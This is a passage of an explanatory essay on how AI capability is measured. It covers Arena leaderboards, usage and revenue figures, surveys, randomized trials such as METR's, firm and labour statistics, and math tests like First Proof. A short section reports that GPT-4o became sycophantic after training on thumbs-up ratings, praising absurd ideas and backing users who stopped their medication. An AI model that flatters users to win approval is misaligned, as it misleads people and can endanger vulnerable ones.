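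Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second in user votes in April 2025, but people who tried it didn't find it better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a version that was "optimized for conversationality" and slightly different from the one it released to the public.

Large developers also received more of the site's data, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 downloadable models shared about 30%. When they trained a model with increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena notes that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Even so, a large gain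 on one kind of question and little elsewhere is what one would expect from Goodhart's law.

Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. Its plans didn't include the rule the critics wanted most, that developers must publish every score. Since November 2025, Arena has also shown the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold, which addresses another of the critics' complaints. They had entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069 with four other models in between. The gap was well within the margin of error, but a reader who saw only the ranks would have thought one copy was better.

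The site also has a commercial conflict of interest. LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, said it earned its revenue by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it worked with. Its chief executive told the podcast Latent Space that nobody can pay to put a model on the public leaderboard or take one off.

### Length, style and flattery

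Arena's own researchers found that presentation helps win votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. They added the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the rating equation, so that models no longer got credit for votes explained by these features, and the ranking changed noticeably. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, because newer models seemed more expressive than older ones.

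This correction can also go too far, because it removes some of the credit a longer answer earns by covering something the other one missed. The bias is more clearly harmful when it outweighs accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Flattery can win approval in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable. Users posted conversations in which the model praised absurd business ideas and supported people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

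OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that limited flattery. The update had passed its usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction.

A thumbs-up, like a vote on Arena, records what someone thinks of an answer before they find out whether it was good advice. Longer use can reveal faults that quick ratings miss. People objected to the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o once millions of them had it. Longer use can also create attachment to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the older model back for subscribers.

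### What people use AI for

Continued use is harder to win than a single vote, because it takes people's time and they can stop if a product doesn't help. But it is hard to tell from total use which abilities people rely on, and these vary a lot between products. In September 2025, OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT, which then had about 700 million weekly users. Around 70% of their messages were unrelated to work. Writing, practical advice and looking up information accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and programming for only about 4% of messages. In the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude, programming made up more than a third of use on Anthropic's chat service at about the same time, so either study alone would give a misleading idea of what AI is good for.

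*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), 25.6% of a sample of individual users gave Codex at least one task in May that would take a person more than eight hours, nearly ten times the share at the start of the year.

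This is good evidence that people are attempting larger tasks with AI, but not that the agent completed them. A language model estimated the task lengths, and OpenAI calls them directional rather than exact. The share would also grow if people simply used Codex more. If 1% of all requests are for tasks that long, someone who makes 10 requests has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and someone who makes 100 has about a 63% chance.

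OpenAI's figures for its own staff need even more care. Codex produces 99.8% of the output tokens employees generate with the company's products, but this isn't its share of the useful work, because an agent that works for hours generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question. Johnston and colleagues found that adoption outside the company was lower and more uneven. Epoch AI's polling found that people who have adopted AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task.

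OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, compares usage directly with benchmark scores. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to the company's most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests to all its models rose only 1.4-fold, so businesses evidently wanted more capable AI as well as more of it. For each of 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and marketing, OpenAI then compared how much GPT-5.6 had improved on the relevant GDPval tasks with how much the department's share of requests to the most capable models had grown.

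The correlation between benchmark gains and usage growth across the 19 departments was 0.34, which is weak evidence of predictive validity. Benchmark gains accounted for about 12% of the variation in usage growth (0.34 squared). Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. Errors in measuring either quantity would tend to lower the correlation, so the relationship could also be stronger than it appears. OpenAI reasonably concludes that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but leave out much of what influences it.

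### Adoption without a much better model

ChatGPT is the clearest case of use growing far faster than capability. A million people signed up within five days of its launch in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Yet the underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, and developers had been paying to use very similar models for months. John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review that the chatbot differed little from those models on standard benchmarks but was easier to use.

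OpenAI trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and offered it free on an ordinary web page. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares the wider AI boom with the spread of the World Wide Web, which was fast because many homes and offices already had computers and modems. Most office work had likewise moved to computers long before ChatGPT, so people could paste an email or a report into it.

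Capability may still have mattered if a small improvement was enough to cross a threshold. Epoch AI describes the "ChatGPT moment" as the point when AI could finally have a reasonably coherent conversation about almost anything. A slightly worse model might have failed often enough that visitors didn't come back. The two explanations are compatible, but neither supports using the number of users as a measure of capability. The number of users grew enormously in two months, but most of the improvement in AI had happened earlier and out of public view.

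Usage can rise because companies add AI to products people already use, even if those people didn't choose it. Google reported in 2025 that the AI summaries in its search results had two billion monthly users, most of whom had presumably just wanted to search the web. Employers can also require AI use. Shopify's chief executive told staff in April 2025 that using AI was now a basic expectation and would be part of their performance reviews. Some employees would have used it anyway, but the company's usage figures can't show how many.

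Revenue is better evidence in one respect, because somebody has decided that the product is worth its price. OpenAI said its annualised revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, up from about $6 billion a year earlier. Growth like that is hard to explain without real demand. But revenue also depends on prices. If a developer halves its price and customers use 50% more, revenue falls by a quarter even though people are getting more from the product. A manager may also buy subscriptions for a whole department because competitors have done so, before anyone knows whether the product helps.

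### What people would pay or give up

Revenue leaves out the value users get without paying for it. Economists call this consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30, and someone who uses a free version has a surplus equal to what it is worth to them.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning its value to users beyond what they pay, for Americans in 2024. They asked users how much money they would want in order to go without it for a month, and the average was $98. Multiplying by about 82 million users and 12 months gives roughly $97 billion a year, many times what AI companies were earning from American users.

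Asking people how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI captures much of the value that revenue misses, but users can misjudge that value, especially if they haven't lived without AI recently. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. And some of what one user gains may come at another's expense. A job applicant might want $200 to stop using AI for cover letters because every other applicant uses it, even if they would all be just as well off if none of them did. Adding up the answers would still count $200 as a benefit for each applicant.

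The method measures how much users value AI, and only indirectly what AI can do. A lonely person might ask for a lot of money to give up a chatbot with ordinary technical abilities.

Surveys of professionals have the same problem. TechRadar's *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* reports that 39% of nearly 1,200 software developers would choose unlimited access to their preferred AI tool over a 10% pay rise, but an imaginary pay rise is much easier to turn down than a real one. The rise would be worth $10,000 a year to someone earning $100,000, while 45% of the developers spent $20 or more a month of their own money on AI tools, which is at least $240 a year. These figures are compatible, because many employers pay for the tools and 79% of developers had recently hit a usage limit in the middle of a task.

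In November 2026, OpenAI published a survey in which it asked its research staff what they would trade to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. iXBT reports that 101 people responded.

These answers imply a surprisingly moderate effect on productivity. If a team of ten would accept losing four people to keep its agents, six people with agents must be worth about as much as ten without. If output is proportional to the number of people, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (10/6). The answer about computing power gives about 1.4 (1/0.7) on the same assumption. By contrast, Anthropic employees said that their own latest model made them 12 times as productive. Researchers who believed that about their agents should be willing to give up about 92% of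 their colleagues to keep them.

The true effect could be larger or smaller than these calculations suggest. Ten researchers rarely produce twice as much as five, since they share computers and sometimes duplicate work, so giving up 40% of them would usually reduce output by less than 40%. The researchers may also value colleagues for things that agents don't yet do well. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports complaints that agents lacked "research taste" and produced low-quality work that needed close checking. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra.

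Several biases probably pushed the answers up. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents help make the product they were valuing. People also tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them. A team that has organised its work around agents would also lose more from a sudden three-month ban than from never having had them.

The researchers' behavior is better evidence than survey estimates, and it suggests that they find agents very useful. OpenAI reported in September that several of its teams saw attendance fall in 2026 at the office hours they held for colleagues with technical problems, and that one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined. However, this evidence concerns troubleshooting, which is among the things agents do best.

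The researchers' use of agents has also grown very quickly. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Emberson's fitted trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows the same pace. But the researchers don't pay these prices, so they have reason to run an agent whenever it might be at all useful.

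Cost matters when comparing agents with people. In another internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. They didn't have to consider the cost of either. At most companies an engineer costs much less than $2,400 a day, so an employer paying list prices for that much agent use might well choose the engineer.

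## Controlled trials and economic statistics

Votes, usage and spending don't show what people would have achieved without AI. Researchers can estimate that with a randomized controlled trial, in which they decide by chance who gets AI, or which tasks people may use it for, so that on average the two groups differ only in that respect. The difference in results between the groups is called the uplift. Comparing users with non-users without randomizing can be badly misleading. If the best programmers in a company adopt AI first, for example, the effect of their skill can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

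### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the best-known trial of AI in skilled work. METR ran the trial in early 2025, recruiting 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects and paying them $150 an hour. On average, they had five years' experience with their project, which had about 1.1 million lines of code.

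Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do for the project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers had defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not affect how they divided their work into tasks. In trials that count finished pieces of code, AI can raise the count just by leading people to split their work into smaller pieces. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

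Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they were wrong about what AI contributed, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people to estimate it.

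Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, and AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best.

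Preliminary tests in the same study may help explain why good benchmark scores hadn't led people to expect this. On several of the projects, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on its own, but it typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count many of those attempts as successes, although the projects' maintainers would probably reject them.

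Still, the trial involved only 16 people working on code they knew very well, and the lower end of the confidence interval is close to no effect. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups on new projects or in unfamiliar code. Some developers also found the work less effortful with AI, a benefit not reflected in completion times.

Other trials had found gains. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes a paper that pooled three randomized trials with 4,867 developers. Those given an AI assistant that suggested code completions finished 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. That fits METR's result fairly well, since METR's developers were very experienced. With newer tools, however, the pattern may have reversed. ITmedia's *「AIが得意なのはベテラン開発者の時短だった」 若手が採られない時代に積み上がる「人材負債」* reports on a 2026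 survey by the research firm SlashData, in which 62% of developers with at least 16 years' experience said AI had reduced the time they spent on repetitive work, compared with 42% of those with two years or less. These are self-reports, but it would make sense if people who can judge an agent's work benefited more from it.

### The February 2026 update

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, did not repeat the 19% slowdown found in its first. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

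Both intervals include zero, but METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he or she avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours.

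Suppose a developer's tasks would all take the same time without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. A trial of all the tasks would show a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps every task that AI speeds up out of the trial, it would show no saving, even though the recorded times are all correct.

METR had also cut developers' pay to $50 an hour, which probably added to their reluctance. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

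The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers' expectations were informative, the tasks missing from the data would probably have raised the average. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed up experienced developers materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

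METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task, speeding up a script that trains a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

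This is good evidence that a better model can make people faster, at least on a task where they can measure their progress after every change. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model helped. Multiplying 1.8 by the earlier estimates wouldn't give that figure, because the people and tasks were different.

Current evidence on how work with AI compares with work without it comes mostly from self-reports. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could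 inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### Tutoring and laboratory work

Outside software, researchers have found it easier to recruit a control group that does not use AI. Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results.

In Sierra Leone, pupils used Google's Gemini tutor in teacher-led sessions for eight weeks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that their mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. A gain of that size moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The strongest pupils gained most. Google has an interest in the result, but the trial is much better evidence of benefit than any mathematics benchmark because it measured the pupils' learning rather than the model's performance.

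*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, together with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor. Benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions, so they don't show how often students will ask it any.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. This may be because students let the tutor do work they would have learned from. A model that solves an exercise gets full marks on a benchmark, even when a student using it would learn more by solving the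 exercise themselves.

These trials differ in the pupils' ages, the subjects and the products, so they can't show that teachers explain the result in Sierra Leone. But they rule out a simple rule for predicting a student's progress from a model's ability, since even the direction of the effect differed between trials.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested a more physical skill by randomly assigning 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with or without help from mid-2025 models. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. Models of that time answered most of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, so they didn't lack textbook knowledge. But a novice who doesn't notice that a sample looks wrong can't ask about it, much as people in the Oxford medical trial left out important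 symptoms.

A trial with 153 people can easily miss a moderate effect, and the models tested are now well over a year old, so that result doesn't prove that current models give novices no help in a laboratory. It does show why a high score on biology questions isn't enough to establish that models help novices there.

### From a faster task to a faster job

Even a perfect estimate of how much AI speeds up a task doesn't give the effect on a job. Suppose AI affects a share p of a job's working time and makes that part s times as fast. The job then takes this fraction of its former time:

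(1 − p) + p/s

If AI does half of a job ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% of its former time (0.5 + 0.05), which is a 1.8-fold speedup. Making the AI still faster would help little, because the job would only be twice as fast even if the AI's half took no time.

Checking reduces the gain further, as it did with GDPval's tasks. If reviewing the AI's output takes a fifth of the task's former time, that adds 0.10 to the job's total time, and the speedup falls to about 1.5 (1/0.65). If the worker must also redo a fifth of the AI's work by hand, that adds another 0.10, and the tenfold speedup on half the job makes the whole job only about 1.3 times as fast as before.

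This calculation assumes that people use AI to do the same work in less time, but they usually change what they do. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) therefore distinguishes time saved on the old mix of tasks, time saved on the new mix, and the gain in value.

If the same job needed no checking and the worker still spent half the day on each part, the worker would do the usual amount of ordinary work and ten times as much of the work that AI speeds up. Producing all that without AI would take 0.5 + 5, or 5.5 days. METR (2026) uses an example in which the value of output is the square root of the product of the two amounts, which would make the day's output worth √10, or about 3.2, times the usual value.

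| Measure | Gain in this example |
|---|---|
| Time saved on the work people did before AI | 1.8 times |
| Value of a day's work | 3.2 times |
| Time saved on the work people do with AI | 5.5 times |

All three numbers describe the same worker and the same AI system, so "AI makes me five times as productive" and "AI makes me twice as productive" can both be honest answers. The order of the three numbers is the same whenever people divide their time sensibly, but the size of the gain in value depends on how useful the extra output is. If the two kinds of work are only useful in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, the gain in value is at most 1.8.

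METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it easy. For example, a researcher might ask an agent for an interactive dashboard that would have taken two days to program, and get it in minutes. Without AI, the researcher would have made a quick chart instead, and the dashboard may be only slightly better. Counting the full two days as time saved could therefore greatly overstate the agent's value.

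Cadillac tasks may explain why people in METR's survey reported a threefold gain in speed but at most a twofold gain in value. They also affect estimates based on finished code. Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex and had AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an engineer by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody can do that much in a day without help, so this is evidence of some real speedup. But Epoch AI treats the estimated time savings as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

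In a research note, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the gain in value from the amount of code people write. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that researchers became about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8) if coding used to take half of their time and other work didn't speed up. This number depends little on how easily code and other research work can substitute for each other, because researchers would have shifted their time accordingly, and the eightfold increase already includes the effect of that shift.

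The eightfold figure is less secure because AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the productivity gain is roughly twofold. Kwa's best guess is 2.5-fold, and others at METR disagree with it.

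More productive researchers don't speed up a company's progress by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of computers. Kwa cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress rises with the 0.55th power of researchers' productivity. By that estimate, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make research and development 1.8 times as fast. Even if Anthropic's employees were 12 times as productive, as they said in informal polls, the company's research would be only about four times as fast (12^0.55).

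### What happened in 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far such gains reach a company's final output. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change in each firm after adoption with the change over the same months in firms that hadn't adopted yet. This isn't a randomized trial, and the comparison is valid only if the firms would have followed similar paths without adopting AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because legal approval and security checks take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to growth.

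After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of finished tasks and projects didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms had moved on to larger tasks, which would have hidden a real gain.

Much of the gain disappeared in code review, where another engineer checks each change before it becomes part of the product. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the average time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each change, and the share of changes they sent back for revision nearly doubled. More employees also had to help review. So the checking time in the calculation above is real, and some of it is spent by colleagues,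 whose work wouldn't appear in a trial that timed only the person using AI.

These are averages over several years of tools, and the data end in March 2026, before the release of the strongest current agents. Firms may also remove the bottleneck. By March, AI agents were writing 23% of review comments. If engineers come to trust the agents' reviews because they are reliable enough, output could rise quickly even if the agents get no better at writing code. But a firm that stops checking may finish more projects and discover the mistakes later.

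### Productivity statistics and the argument from delay

One way to estimate AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy is to multiply the share of work that AI affects by the logarithm of the speedup. According to METR's note on task substitution, Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic used this method in 2025. They found that people regularly used Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of US work, weighted by wages, and that Claude cut the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Multiplying 0.11 by ln 5 gives a productivity gain of about 17%.

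METR considers that too high. Tamkin and McCrory used an official list of tasks with broad entries such as preparing memos and reports, and people probably use Claude for the memos where it helps most. A fivefold speedup on those memos doesn't mean the same speedup on every memo. The share of work affected matters just as much. According to Fortune, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI will make only 4.6% of tasks in the US economy more efficient. If those tasks make up 4.6% of wages, the same fivefold speedup would produce a gain of about 7%.

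The national statistics don't yet clearly show a gain of either size. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Data center construction is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history, but most of the money is spent on imports, and GDP counts only domestic production. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $70 million on imported chips, the direct addition to GDP is $30 million. Furman estimates that data center construction and the accompanying stock market boom have together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

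The lack of a visible boom in such figures is weak evidence that AI isn't very capable, though sceptics sometimes cite it. Suppose a fifth of all workers use AI for a quarter of their hours and finish that work in half the time. That would be an impressive technology, but it would save only 2.5% of all working hours (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5). Spread over three years, the gain is less than one percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity growth. Many of the most impressive things AI does, such as proving theorems, also add almost nothing to GDP in the year they happen.

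Economists also have a historical reason to expect a delay. General-purpose technologies, which affect most industries, tend to bring large productivity gains only after businesses reorganize around them. American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains came in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the same layout. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor and they could rearrange the factory around the flow of work. A software firm that gives its engineers agents but keeps its old review process is in much the same position as those early owners. Acemoglu, who is sceptical about AI's economic effects, also wrote in Fortune that productivity gains from any technology require reorganization, further investment and better skills.

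The argument from delay answers the sceptics' objection, but it isn't evidence that AI is capable. A useless technology would also leave productivity unchanged, and its supporters could say the benefits were still to come. One test of the argument is whether firms that adopted agents early begin to outperform others as they reorganize. Chen and Stratton's data cover too short a period with strong agents to settle this.

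The need to reorganize work could explain the lack of a clear productivity boom better for some kinds of AI than for others. Electric motors required new factories because a motor can't rearrange a factory. An AI system that could do everything a remote employee does, including learning the job and asking colleagues for help, would need far less reorganization, because firms already know how to hire remote employees. If such systems were cheap and widely available, their effects should appear within a few years at most. The lack of a boom is therefore evidence against the claim that AI can already replace most office workers, but it is only weak evidence about whether AI is very good at particular tasks.

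### Investment and jobs as evidence of capability

Companies build data centers because of what they expect AI to do, so their investment is a forecast, though some people treat its size as evidence of great capability. Construction adds to GDP even if the computers later stand idle. Investors may have good private information about future models, but they have overbuilt before, even with technologies that worked, such as railways in the nineteenth century and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.

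Job losses seem more convincing because they concern work that people no longer do. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a November report by two American research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly held back on hiring rather than dismissing people. The groups name AI as a possible cause.

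The 1.5 million figure depends on a trend line, which is a much weaker comparison than a control group. If white-collar employment would have grown more slowly anyway, part of the gap isn't a loss. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. AI probably wasn't the main cause of the early decline, because April 2023 was only a month after the release of GPT-4, and no AI system could then do a day's office work on its own. AI could still account for much more of the gap in 2026 than it did at the start.

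Young programmers are the most suggestive case. ITmedia cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that by September 2025 the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its 2022 peak, while employment of older developers had grown. We would expect this if AI did the simple work that firms used to give beginners. But firms short of money also tend to stop hiring beginners first, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

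Chen and Stratton provide a better comparison, and they found no clear effect of coding agents on employment. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment at firms that adopted agents. The estimate for engineers alone is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a substantial loss of engineering jobs remains possible. The method would also miss a decline that affected firms equally whether or not they had adopted AI.

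Even a proven link between AI and reduced hiring wouldn't show that AI can do the jobs companies have stopped filling. Hiring statistics would look the same whether a company stopped recruiting graduates because AI already does their work or because it expects AI to do that work next year.

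## Unsolved problems as tests

A new mathematical proof is much easier to interpret than a gap in hiring figures, which interest rates might also explain. If an AI system proves something that no mathematician had proved, it can't have memorised the proof. Interpreting the result also doesn't require choosing a comparison group, as it did for GPT-4's bar exam score. The proof is also valuable in itself, unlike another correct answer to an old exam question. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, consider this the more fundamental advantage of testing models on open problems, because a success directly measures whether AI can advance a field.

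An open problem isn't necessarily hard, though. Hardly anyone had tried some of the Paul Erdős questions that Thomas Bloom collects on his website. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Even when no proof of a problem exists, a model can recall a closely related proof.

### First Proof

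*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to rule out memorised answers without using open problems. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had kept the proofs off the internet. They called this an experiment and not a benchmark, since it had few questions and no formal grading.

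In the organisers' own tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI spent a week on the questions with an unreleased model, which its staff guided by hand. OpenAI believes at least five of its ten attempts are probably correct, and it withdrew its claim to a sixth after outside mathematicians examined it.

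For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems each had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help. Thirty specialists then reviewed the anonymous solutions as they would for a journal, with two or three reading each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. GPT-5.5 Pro passed on five with a single prompt per problem, at a total cost of $117. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that calls the same model many times, passed on six for about $3,200, but a technical fault stopped it from answering another.

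Three of the systems solved a problem by Richard Schwartz, who had earlier proved a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands. It was a variant that his published proof didn't cover. Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. All three systems adapted his proof, and two never cited it. Adapting the proof was useful mathematical work, but it isn't much evidence of originality. A problem about randomly disturbed equations provided better evidence, because ProofCouncil's solution took a different route from the human solution and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

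The score of seven out of ten doesn't measure the share of research problems that AI could solve in June. The organisers accepted only problems with proofs of at most eight pages, which made the test easier than research in general. They also tried the problems on several other leading models beforehand, and none solved any of the ten, which made the test harder.

First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, in October, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. GPT-6 Astra's entire run cost $36. With so few problems, two more solutions than in June could easily be luck, but each problem was solved by at least one system, and the limit on proof length had risen to 12 pages. More elaborate software didn't always help. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, another scaffold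 that used GPT-6 Astra, solved only four.

A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none of the problems. Reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model in December 2025, so it was at least half a year behind on this test. In May, Epoch AI had measured a lag of only about four months on general benchmarks, so those benchmarks would have been a poor guide to how well a downloadable model does on new proofs.

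### Epoch AI's open problems

First Proof needs about thirty experts for every round. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems avoids this by using 50 unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is extremely hard, but a computer can check it in a moment by comparing the rows. In August a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

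Epoch AI originally counted a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas were clearly the AI's. It credited people with one problem because one of them said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September it added the label "human + AI" for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis needs a yes-or-no answer. That is reasonable for measuring what AI makes possible, but it would overstate what AI can do alone.

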